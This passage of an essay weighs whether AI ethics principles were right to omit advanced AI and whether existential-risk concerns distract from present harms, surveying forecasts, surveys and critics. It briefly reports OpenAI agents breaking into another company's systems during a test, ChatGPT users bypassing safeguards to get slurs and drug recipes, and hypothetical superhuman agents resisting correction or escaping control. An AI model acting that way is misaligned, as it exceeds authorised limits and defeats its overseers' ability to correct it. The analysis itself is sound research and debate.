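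Russell suggests that once researchers have a reliable method, a similar rule could require software to conform to approved designs before anyone sells it or connects it to the internet. Until then, a strict burden of proof might amount to a ban on the most capable systems. Russell doubts that a ban on general-purpose AI research would work, because much of the progress consists of ideas on whiteboards. A burden of proof that applied at deployment would be easier to enforce than a ban on research, but it would not cover a system that could do serious harm before its developers deployed it.

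## Was it reasonable to leave advanced AI out?

In 2019 many drafters had a reasonable case for leaving advanced AI out, but not the one people usually made, that the whole subject was speculation. Drafters rarely wrote down any other reason, so a fair judgment also has to consider the arguments they could have made about usefulness, credibility and timing. By late 2026 the omission is much harder to defend.

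### The charge of speculation

Luciano Floridi, the philosopher who reportedly threatened to leave the EU expert group over its long-term passage, put the argument most vividly. His essay *Should we be afraid of AI?* (2016) compares the future of AI to a dark room, where some people panic about monsters and others turn on the light to avoid bumping into the furniture. He called "true AI" "utterly implausible". The furniture stood for existing problems such as Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that the company withdrew after 16 hours because Twitter users had taught it to praise Hitler.

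Floridi argued that superintelligence was possible only in the sense that the idea contains no contradiction, because nothing in computer science suggested how anyone would build it. He didn't think this kind of possibility was worth planning for. People who already feel unwell could be ill tomorrow, and they may sensibly plan for it. They could also be butterflies dreaming that they are human, but nobody plans for that. In an earlier Financial Times article, *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*, he granted the physicist Stephen Hawking's point that full AI could end the human race, and added that the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse could too.

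He bet on his view by promising to eat a plate of aubergine, which he hates, if a program won the gold medal in a well-known Turing test competition by July 2018. In a Turing test, judges question a machine and a person and try to tell which is which. No program had won the medal by then.

Floridi's demand for evidence was fair, and in 2016 nobody could describe a route to human-level AI that most researchers accepted. But not knowing how to build something is a reason to be very unsure about when it will arrive. To justify calling human-level AI "utterly implausible", Floridi also needed to argue that the missing ideas would not be found.

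The Next Web (2016) answered him with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. This was a poor argument, because having faster chips doesn't mean knowing how to build a mind. It has still held up better than its reasoning warranted, since much of developers' later progress came from training bigger models with more computing power.

Calo, an American law professor, made a more careful case in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2017). He found nothing in the research literature that pointed towards a machine with the full intelligence of even a lower mammal. He also doubted that a machine could be primitive enough to pursue one arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips, yet advanced enough to outwit all of humanity. The roboticist Rodney Brooks raised a similar objection, and Russell's answer, that a machine can understand what people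 want without wanting it too, works against both.

Calo's conclusion gives little support to leaving advanced AI out of ethics principles. He objected to "disproportionate attention", mainly because it might distract policymakers from present harms. One clause on advanced AI in a list of twenty would hardly be disproportionate, and he conceded that even a remote chance of catastrophe would deserve some thought.

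### What the "real" experts thought

Hagendorff's remark that "real" experts generally find strong AI "rather absurd" is poorly supported. Hagendorff cites Calo, who wrote that warnings of an AI apocalypse come almost exclusively from people without work experience in the field, such as Hawking, Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom. Calo cites a news article in which Brooks says that the alarmists "don't work in AI themselves". The claim about a whole field's opinion is therefore based on one expert's description of his opponents. Calo doesn't quite agree with the claim either, because he had met established computer scientists who held some version of the doomsday view.

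In the same paragraph, Hagendorff cites a survey by Müller and Bostrom (2016), *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. In 2012 and 2013, they invited 549 people to say when machines would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and 170 responded. The median respondent gave a 50% chance by 2040, and only 4% said the chance would never reach 50%.

The respondents were not typical. Of the 170 replies, 72 came from people who had attended conferences on AGI in Oxford, which Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted. Only about a tenth of the Greek AI association's members answered. The best check is the 29 replies from the 100 most-cited authors in AI. Those 29 gave a median date of 2050, and on average they put the chance that such machines would lead to an existential catastrophe at 8%, compared with 18% for the whole sample.

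Even if all 71 authors who didn't reply thought the idea absurd, about a dozen of the 100 must have given it an even chance by 2050. Most leading researchers may still have agreed with Brooks, but the survey shows that a good number did not.

Opinion had also changed. Hagendorff's remark would have been more accurate in 2006, when 41% of those who voted at a conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would take more than 50 years.

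Katja Grace and colleagues began a larger series of surveys in 2016, when the median researcher gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task within about 45 years. By 2023 the median date was 2047, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts. The same review shows that these dates are fragile, since the median moved by more than 69 years when the survey asked about the full automation of labour instead. A machine that beats people at every task could presumably do every job, so most of that gap must come from the wording of the question.

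Another weakness of the danger estimates is that they may depend on who agreed to answer. Half of the respondents in 2023 put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or similarly permanent disempowerment, at 5% or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main American association, read the questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them assumed the doomsday view. If others declined for the same reason, the survey overstates how worried the field was.

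Researchers can also think advanced AI is possible without being very worried about it. University College London surveyed more than 4,200 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks, while 9% thought the opposite. Only 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry. A drafter who wanted a set of principles to reflect the field's opinion would have given advanced AI a minor place in it, but most drafters gave it less than that.

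### A small chance of a very large harm

An unlikely harm can deserve attention if it is large enough. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts it surveys regularly how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance by 2050 at 1% if progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, and at 5% if progress is rapid.

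At the lower figure, a 1% chance of killing a tenth of eight billion people amounts to 8 million expected deaths. If a passage in a prominent principle set led to research that reduced that chance by one part in ten thousand, it would save 800 lives on average. Drafters who thought the experts were exaggerating a hundredfold would still expect it to save eight, which seems enough to justify adding a paragraph. The one in ten thousand is the weakest number here, because nobody has measured what such passages achieve, and they may save nobody, however large the danger.

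Floridi objects that this kind of reasoning would justify worrying about anything. By the same logic, he says, people should carry a wooden stake in case they meet a vampire. The arithmetic supports him. Suppose someone warns that loan software will summon a demon and kill everyone on Earth, and a bank manager gives this a one-in-a-billion chance. The expected toll is eight deaths, the same number the sceptical drafter calculated for a badly designed machine, so multiplying probability by deaths doesn't distinguish the two risks.

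Nothing supports the probability given for the demon, and somebody could just as easily claim that switching the software off will summon it, in which case the two worries cancel out. The case for AI risk, by contrast, has a mechanism, milder examples of it in existing systems, and many informed people who put the risk at 1% or more. Those estimates may be badly wrong, but people insure their houses against risks smaller than 1%.

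Floridi's objection does succeed against one form of the argument. If the death toll includes everyone who might have lived in later centuries, as in Patrick Lin's example, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of catastrophe would outweigh most present concerns. But on the estimates available in 2019, advanced AI would still have qualified for inclusion if drafters had left those future people out of the count or ignored every chance below one in a million.

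### Advice that people can use

The best reason for leaving advanced AI out of a code for practitioners seems to be that a guideline should tell people what to do, and in 2019 nobody could tell an engineer how to keep a superhuman machine under control. Drafters could have taken the danger seriously and still seen no point in writing about it. Russell's complaint about requiring AI to be "safe and controllable" supports this reason.

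However, drafters did not require usable instructions before including other subjects. Hagendorff found that almost all of the 22 guidelines he reviewed suggest that technical solutions exist, but only two contain any genuinely technical explanation. An engineer looking for help with fairness in one of the others would have found it mentioned, with no method for achieving it. Most of these documents would have been nearly empty if they had covered only subjects for which they could give usable instructions.

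Advice doesn't have to be technical, either. The IEEE's triggers for a special review and the first version of the paper on superintelligence policy by Bostrom and colleagues both date from 2016. A telephone company's staff would have little use for such material, but governments could have used it. The argument from usefulness is therefore a better defence of a company's code than of a text by the OECD or the EU.

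Advice remains scarce. Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that people still lack clear frameworks even for thinking about what would happen if AI systems designed their own successors.

### The cost of sounding like science fiction

Drafters who mentioned superintelligence risked ridicule. In 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, gave its annual Luddite Award to the "scientists and luminaries" who had warned of an AI apocalypse. Floridi called believers in an intelligence explosion the Church of Singularitarians. A drafter with ten other principles to defend might well have dropped one on superintelligence, and the EU expert group's experience suggests that such a principle could take up a lot of the drafters' time.

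The public was much less dismissive of advanced AI. *Will there be Superintelligence and will it hate us?* (Wilks, 2019) begins with a poll in which 57% of 1,004 registered American voters called AI a threat to the human race. Wilks, an AI researcher, then argues that they were wrong. A clause on advanced AI would therefore have reduced a document's credibility mainly with officials, companies and some academics. The endorsements of the Asilomar and Beijing principles show that the loss was bearable even with these groups.

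The appeal to credibility is also somewhat circular. If every drafter omits a subject because including it would look odd, it will keep looking odd, whatever the evidence for it. A drafter who relied on credibility needed another reason to think the subject did not belong.

By 2026, leaving advanced AI out had largely become a greater risk to credibility than discussing it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes the risk of AI escaping human control as "once the stuff of science fiction" and now a more pressing concern. In the poll it reports, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Leading industry researchers have changed their tone too. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki,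 calls the idea of racing ahead at all costs "absurd".

### "We can update them later"

Principles are easier to change than laws, so a drafter in 2019 could have planned to add a clause on advanced AI when it was closer and people knew more about the systems. Text written early can easily prepare people for the wrong thing, and the EU expert group's picture of AI was out of date within four years.

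The plan works if the warning comes well before the danger and people can agree in that time on a text and how to apply it.

The interval may be short. In July 2025, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician, and concluded that there was "plenty of time" to work on superintelligence. This view had respectable support. In an earlier survey by the field's main professional association, 76% of 475 researchers thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence.

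One year later, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to control the pace. They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing their companies down. AI companies benefit when people think they are close to a breakthrough, which may be a reason to discount the first claim, but it doesn't explain why their employees would make this request.

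In a Council on Foreign Relations survey of 350 foreign policy experts, only 5% thought that domestic institutions such as regulators and courts would keep pace with AI.

The Beijing principles and the EU guidelines promise updates, but neither sets a date for a review. Such a promise is more useful if someone is responsible for keeping it. Drafters who intended to wait could have specified a reviewer, a deadline and a few events that would bring the deadline forward, and they could have done so without taking a position on superintelligence. Some early provisions on advanced AI also proved relevant. The Asilomar clause on recursive self-improvement dates from January 2017, and Conitzer considers that idea to have been abstract and futuristic "until recently", when AI companies started to pursue it.

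### The evidence in late 2026

The shortest timeline among prominent forecasts comes from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its automated ones. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

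Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, so work that once took 17 months takes ten. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was under 4% even in their most aggressive forecast.

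That is a lot to rest on one estimate for one company. METR would not have been surprised by any overall figure from 1.3 to 3, and at the bottom of that range AI would contribute a factor of only about 1.2. The group published quickly and warned of possible errors, though it doubted that they would change the main conclusions. Several cruder methods, such as extending the recent trend in a straight line, gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their agreement is less reassuring because they share much of the same recent data.

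Other forecasters expect a longer wait. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median for full automation. Hong's tests for Epoch AI support some caution. No model met the group's standard for its own staff, and the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts, which are serious faults in a researcher. But Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, only about two years after the debate.

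The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects AGI later still. In April and May 2026, the median expert put the chance of AGI this century at 80% and, if it does arrive this century, expected it in 2050, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). After accounting for the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, the chance of AGI by 2039 is roughly one in five.

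| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, most-cited authors, 2013 | Does most jobs as well as a typical person | Even chance by 2050 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Outperforms people at every task | Even chance by 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | Outperforms the top tenth of professionals in every desk job, at limited cost | 2050, if this century |
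| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Replaces the best human AI researchers | Probably 2027 |

The 2013 and 2026 forecasts both give the year 2050, but the 2026 milestone is far more demanding, so expectations did change. A machine could do most jobs as well as a typical person long before it could beat the top tenth of lawyers, accountants and programmers.

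The panel has also been too cautious at least twice. In April its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR put one model at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier round in which the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 30% or less. AI helped to prove one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. Both examples come from fields where answers are easy to check, so they don't prove that the panel is wrong about lawyers.

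Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) that AI's effects will spread over decades. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and say organisations adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. They prefer policies that make society resilient to many kinds of shock over policies designed around superintelligence. Their argument fits hospitals and banks well but seems weaker for AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research immediately. In a joint essay in late 2025 with several of the AI Futures forecasters, they agreed that much stronger AI would not be a normal technology if developers built and deployed it soon. The two groups mostly disagree about whether that will happen.

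Evidence has also accumulated about how AI behaves, not only about what it can do. OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during a test, and METR's August 2026 investigation of them shows that AI can already act well outside the limits its developers intended.

### What a drafter could believe, then and now

In 2019 a well-informed drafter could reasonably think that human-level AI was probably decades away, that experts disagreed about it, and that no engineer knew how to control a machine much smarter than people. A company that made speech recognition software had good reason to write only about its own products. Governments and international bodies had less excuse for leaving advanced AI out, because they were writing general texts that they wanted to last. Despite their uncertainty, they could have added a sentence that named a danger and said who would review it and when.

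Floridi's stronger belief, that true AI was utterly implausible, went beyond the evidence even then. He and the most-cited authors who thought it might take until 2050 were right that nobody knew how to build it, but only the authors' conclusion allowed for surprises.

In late 2026 it is no longer reasonable to be confident that full automation won't happen during the life of a document written today. It is still reasonable to expect it in 2040 or later, as Erdil does, and to think the AI Futures Project has made too much of a single estimate. But a general set of principles could easily remain in force for ten years, and anyone who leaves advanced AI out of one now is assuming that even the slower forecasts are too early. A bank writing rules for its loan software doesn't have to assume this, and can leave advanced AI out as reasonably as it could in 2019.

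## Do present harms and future risks compete for attention?

Present harms and future risks do compete for some things, such as inspectors' hours and places on a summit agenda. But there is little evidence that concern about superintelligence has reduced public sympathy or money for the victims of today's AI. The question matters for AI principles because, while the usual complaint is that they neglect superintelligence, one group of critics argues that writing about it draws attention away from people harmed by existing software. If that is true, drafters who left it out may have helped those people.

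### The charge of distraction

The argument predates ChatGPT. In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Demarcations*, Hanssen and Nichele (2019) warned that debates about AGI might overshadow the need to govern narrow systems already in use. They also feared that worst-case scenarios would damage the reputation of narrow AI. That second concern is closer to the Center for Data Innovation's complaint about the EU draft than to a concern for victims.

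The dispute over present harms and future risks became a public quarrel in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Gebru, Bender and colleagues on the dangers of large language models. Within days, they objected in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023) that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, including the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the rapid spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They blamed longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions, and called it a "dangerous ideology". They also thought that talk of "powerful digital minds" shifts responsibility from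 the builders to the machines. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have".

"None" was an overstatement, because the same statement praises the letter's call for watermarks to help people tell real media from synthetic. The statement's complaint about priorities is stronger. A pause on training anything more powerful than GPT-4 would have left GPT-4 on sale and done nothing for the artists whose work companies had taken or the workers traumatised by filtering its output.

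In June 2023, a *Nature* editorial made a similar argument and urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". The editors compared the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand and said that the picture of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies because "it encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), the editors also worried that such warnings fuel a race between nations and let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

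Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen (2024), in *Talking existential risk into being*, tried to give the suspicion about motives a philosophical basis. They used a test from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that in an honest discussion, what people say should be true, they should mean it, and saying it should respect the norms of the situation. Anyone who fails one of these conditions may be playing a "strategic game", meaning that they influence others by something other than a better argument. The team applied the test to the claim that AGI is possible or even inevitable and could wipe out humanity, and concluded that the claim falls short on all three conditions.

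Their case on truth is their weakest. They argue that nobody can explain a mind by describing the parts of a brain, just as nobody can explain the 2008 financial crisis atom by atom, and conclude that the hope of building an intelligent machine rests on a confusion. This may be a good argument about consciousness or understanding, but the danger depends on what a machine can do. Knight Capital's trading system did its damage without understanding anything.

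The critics are more persuasive when they question the sincerity of warnings about future risks. Sam Altman warned about the existential risks of AGI while running a company whose mission was to build it, and OpenAI lobbied to weaken parts of the EU's AI law while publicly calling for regulation. In September 2023 the British government disbanded its independent advisory board on AI ethics without announcing it, while its new task force on frontier AI, led by a technology investor, was hiring safety researchers. Before the government's AI summit that November, 122 organisations complained in an open letter that industry voices dominated the summit and that it was neglecting the people they represented. These events are about as close as the critics come to documenting one agenda replacing the other, although the timing alone doesn't prove that the board closed because of the task force. Insincerity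 also wouldn't make a warning wrong, and Westerstrand and her colleagues admit that they can't know anyone's motives and that some people who warn of extinction believe it.

### AlgorithmWatch's more moderate version

The non-profit AlgorithmWatch accepts that AI carries long-term risks but objects to making AGI the sole focus (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*). It would rather assess how systems affect fundamental rights, investigate working conditions and discrimination, and build institutions able to cope with "whatever future arrives".

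Loi and colleagues blame the competition between present harms and future risks mainly on calculations that count everyone who might ever live, because no violation of a living person's rights can then matter as much as even a 1% chance of extinction. They agree that work on present and future problems could be complementary in theory, but say it can't be in practice while "one framework is designed to override the other".

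That is a fair description of a strict longtermist, but people can worry about advanced AI without being one. The expert estimates in the previous section justify some attention even if future generations count for nothing. Häggström still thinks the longtermist argument is valid, but he has become less keen on using it in public. He finds it simpler to tell people that they and their families could die within years, and he suspects that talking about distant centuries makes the risk sound less urgent than it is.

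Loi and colleagues also argue that a focus on the far future suits AI companies because it doesn't threaten their current business. Some responses, such as funding research on how to control superintelligence, don't threaten it, but a pause would, and so would the tools for slowing development that employees of those companies requested in 2026. Swoboda and colleagues add that companies in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, have usually played down the dangers of their products. AI may be an exception, since a warning about a future product also advertises how powerful it will be.

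### The complaint from safety researchers

Häggström found that nearly all the calls for the other side to step back came from AI ethics, though he had expected them from both AI ethics and AI safety. The safety researchers he talks to hardly ever object to work on bias or privacy, but they resent it when ethicists call AI safety harmful and want them to stop discussing it. Apart from an occasional snide remark, the closest he found to such a call from the safety side was a statement by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning. Hinton called machines much smarter than people a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but added that these problems "need to be confronted urgently". Häggström accuses Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres of quoting Hinton without that addition.

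Häggström acknowledges that he sympathises with the safety side, and he relies on conversations and on literature he knows. The asymmetry may also have a less flattering explanation, which is that researchers in a field with wealthy backers have little need to ask those in a neighbouring field for a share of the attention.

Engineers complain that demands from AI ethics for "justice" or "inclusivity" are too vague to build into a model, an objection Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument. Stuart Russell said much the same about requiring AI to be "safe and controllable", so the criticism applies to AI safety as well as AI ethics.

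The most developed reply to the *Nature* editorial concerns the burden of proof. Huw Price, a philosopher who co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, sums it up as "big bang, low bar", meaning that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can ignore it. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) uses the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals in cold weather. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of one catastrophe in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. For a technology that might kill everyone, Price suggests a very crude upper limit on risk based on commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident in ten million flights. The 5% figure from the 2023 survey of AI researchers is 500,000 times that rate.

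This is a good reason not to follow *Nature* in dismissing existential risk as "fearmongering". But Price's rule only identifies which dangers people should keep in view. The ethicists' criticism is about how people divide limited resources, and the rule can't be used to work out how many of a regulator's twenty staff should work on superintelligence.

### What the survey experiments found

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether doomsday headlines make people care less about present harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people, recruiting 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

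Participants were split into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions on a single topic, which was AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. The fourth group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

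As intended, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of *immediate* harms. A negative number would suggest that the headlines distracted people from those harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | February | May | June |
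|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

After Hoes and Gilardi correct for the number of hypotheses they tested, only the first figure, +0.18, is clearly distinguishable from chance, and it is evidence against distraction. The −0.42 is the only result that supports the ethicists, and it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance after the correction. The larger June study did not reproduce it. People in that study also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms more likely, whichever headlines they had read.

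An earlier survey of students by Daniel Friedrich had a similar result. According to BlueDot Impact's *Are AI safety and AI ethics memetic rivals*, students whom Friedrich prompted to think about AI safety were more supportive of solving AI ethics problems, and those who worried about one tended to worry about the other.

These experiments address a narrower question than the one in dispute. Participants could rate every harm as very worrying, because a high score for extinction doesn't limit the score they can give bias. They also rated the impact of existential and immediate harms about equally, which is a strange opinion if taken literally and suggests that the impact scale doesn't measure much. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also very different from being exposed to years of news coverage.

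*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, treats Hoes and Gilardi's findings as evidence against distraction in individuals. Because the public doesn't set research budgets or committee agendas, the review leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

### Money, research papers and lawmakers' time

Whether two fields compete for money depends on whether the total is fixed. Häggström points out that publicity for AI safety might make people more interested in the effects of AI generally, and some of that interest could extend to AI ethics. Suppose funders spend $100 million on the two fields, and ethics gets $60 million. If interest in superintelligence raises the total to $150 million but cuts the share for ethics to 45%, ethics gets $67.5 million, which is more money but a smaller share.

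The available figures can't show which of these stories is right, because they don't show what the donors would have funded otherwise. Loi and colleagues cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a large American funder with roots in effective altruism, directed to AI safety research. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms, without saying over what period.

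Swoboda and colleagues looked for signs that attention to present harms had declined in 2023 and 2024 and found few. Google searches on AI ethics and related harms held steady or grew, and ethics organisations continued to receive grants. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes. Swoboda and colleagues were also unconvinced that talk of extinction had caused the investment boom, since the release of ChatGPT explains both the boom and the alarm.

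Risto Uuk, one of the authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. The bigger problem is that interest in all AI topics rose sharply after ChatGPT, so interest in ethics could have grown and still have grown more slowly than it would have without the warnings about extinction. The evidence is enough to reject the claim that existential risk displaced most interest in AI ethics, but it can't rule out a modest loss.

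Roytburg and Miller classed 2,874 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 as purely about safety, 2,959 as purely about ethics and 609 as mixed. The first two counts are close partly because of which sources they sampled. They included two ethics conferences, with 1,473 papers between them before filtering, but only one specialist conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, with 130. They also left out preprints and company reports, where safety researchers publish a good deal. Because the counts are totals for the whole period, they don't show whether one field grew at the other's expense.

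Roytburg and Miller also warn that a handful of people hold the two fields together, but most of this concentration comes from the ordinary tendency of research networks to have hubs. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest co-author chains linking the fields, and the figure was still 53% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random. Their evidence that the fields are separate is stronger. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

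Present harms and future risks compete most clearly for time on a meeting's agenda, because that time is fixed. At Britain's two-day AI summit in 2023, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth dealt with democracy, rights and fairness. Swoboda and colleagues defend this emphasis by arguing that international meetings should discuss global problems, as climate summits discuss warming and not local air pollution. That is reasonable if other meetings cover the remaining subjects, but the 122 organisations that wrote to the prime minister evidently doubted that they would.

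### Do "near-term" and "long-term" describe the disagreement?

Part of the disagreement comes from the labels "near-term" and "long-term". Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued in 2020 that these labels combine several separate distinctions: how capable the AI is, how soon its effects would be felt, how certain they are and how extreme they could be. (Prunkl later co-wrote the paper with Swoboda and Uuk.) The table applies Prunkl and Whittlestone's distinctions to four concerns.

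| Concern | AI involved | Timing | Certainty | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan software rejects qualified black applicants | Existing | Now | Documented in similar systems | Serious for each applicant |
| Biased lending widens gaps in wealth over generations | Existing | Decades | Plausible but hard to measure | Whole communities |
| A model helps someone create a pandemic | Existing or slightly better | Possibly soon | Disputed | Catastrophic |
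| A superhuman agent resists correction | Does not exist yet | Disputed | Disputed | Possibly existential |

Only the first and last rows fit the usual labels. The second is a long-term effect of narrow AI, and the third is an extreme danger that doesn't require superintelligence. Someone who says they work on "long-term" AI could mean any of the last three rows.

The distinctions also matter for drafting principles. Rejecting superintelligence as too speculative doesn't justify leaving out slow effects or severe misuse, but a heading such as the EU draft's "Potential longer-term concerns" makes it easy to drop them all together.

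Present harms may also contribute to future catastrophes. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political effects of existing systems could worsen other existential risks, even without superhuman AI. Loi and colleagues describe one such path, in which human rights violations weaken democracies and leave them unable to cooperate against a threat to everyone. They consider this path to collapse about as plausible as one caused by a machine with the wrong goals, and criticize longtermists for neglecting it. They give no estimate for either path and concede that their claim of neglect needs empirical research.

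### Proposals for ending the division

Most proposals for reconciling the two groups ask them to cooperate without first settling who is right about superintelligence. Seth Baum suggested in 2018 that the more important division was between people who develop AI for its intellectual interest and those who want it to benefit society. Researchers worried about present AI and those worried about future AI would both belong to the second group, and could jointly promote better norms, research and policy. In 2019, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh called the divide between near-term and long-term concerns a mistake. Their main reason, which Price quotes, was that future decisions "might be heavily constrained by decisions made now".

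In 2021, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorised agreement" from constitutional law. People who disagree about principles can often agree on a particular measure, each for their own reasons, as when a Christian and an atheist both support a hospital. In 2023, Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher recommended assessing a risk separately from the politics around it. On that advice, people should consider how Altman benefits from warnings about AGI when they discuss OpenAI's influence, but not when they estimate the likelihood of losing control of AGI.

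Häggström wants an alliance against a third group, the accelerationists, who think the greatest danger is that caution and regulation will delay the benefits of AI. He takes his argument from the blogger Scott Alexander. Within two weeks of ChatGPT's release, users had found ways to make it produce racist slurs and recipes for methamphetamine, despite OpenAI's efforts to prevent this. Alexander concluded that people who want less racist AI and people who fear being killed by it have the same problem, because the leading companies don't know how to control their systems.

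This works well for slurs that OpenAI didn't want, but less well for harms that a company is content with. A bank could use its loan software to avoid lending in poor neighbourhoods, and better methods of control would only help it do so. Many ethicists are asking who decides what a system is for, and solving the control problem would not answer that question.

Trust is also a problem for the proposed alliance. Torres argues that safety researchers and accelerationists come from the same techno-optimist movements, and that the former will join the AI race as soon as they think they can control the result. Häggström finds this mostly unfair, but concedes that the heads of the three leading AI companies continued the race after signing a warning about extinction.

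In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) sort the ways the two fields deal with each other into radical confrontation, disengagement, compartmentalised coexistence and "critical bridging". Roytburg and Miller's suggestions are good examples of bridging. They suggest that researchers test whether a model can resist attempts to bypass its safeguards while treating different groups fairly. They also want each field to use the other's methods. Safety researchers' techniques for looking inside neural networks could help an auditor discover why a mortgage algorithm rejects black applicants, and ethicists' methods for consulting affected people could help decide which values an AI should follow.

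### Where the two agendas meet and where they part

People who disagree about superintelligence might still agree on the need for outside audits. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, a 2023 *TIME* article by Brauner and Chan, recommends them for both present harms and future risks. An auditor could check whether a face recognition system misidentifies some ethnic groups more often than others, and whether a powerful model could escape its developers' control. Both checks require access to the system, independence from its maker and freedom to report bad news, so a law that guaranteed these would help ethicists and safety researchers equally.

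The agreement covers the power to audit better than it covers what to audit. Someone still has to decide whether next month's team will test loan software or a frontier model, and the two tests often require different specialists.

The conflict is visible in rules that apply only to the largest models. Such rules make sense to someone whose main fear is loss of control, because only a few companies can train these models and a regulator can concentrate on them. But the rules don't help people harmed by small programs such as COMPAS, the biased program for predicting reoffending, which would fall far below any such threshold.

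Newsom vetoed a California bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models in 2024. According to Swoboda and colleagues, he objected that smaller, specialised models could prove equally or more disruptive. He also worried about burdening the state's AI companies. A concern with narrower systems therefore helped to defeat a measure against extreme risks, which is the reverse of what one would expect from the distraction argument.

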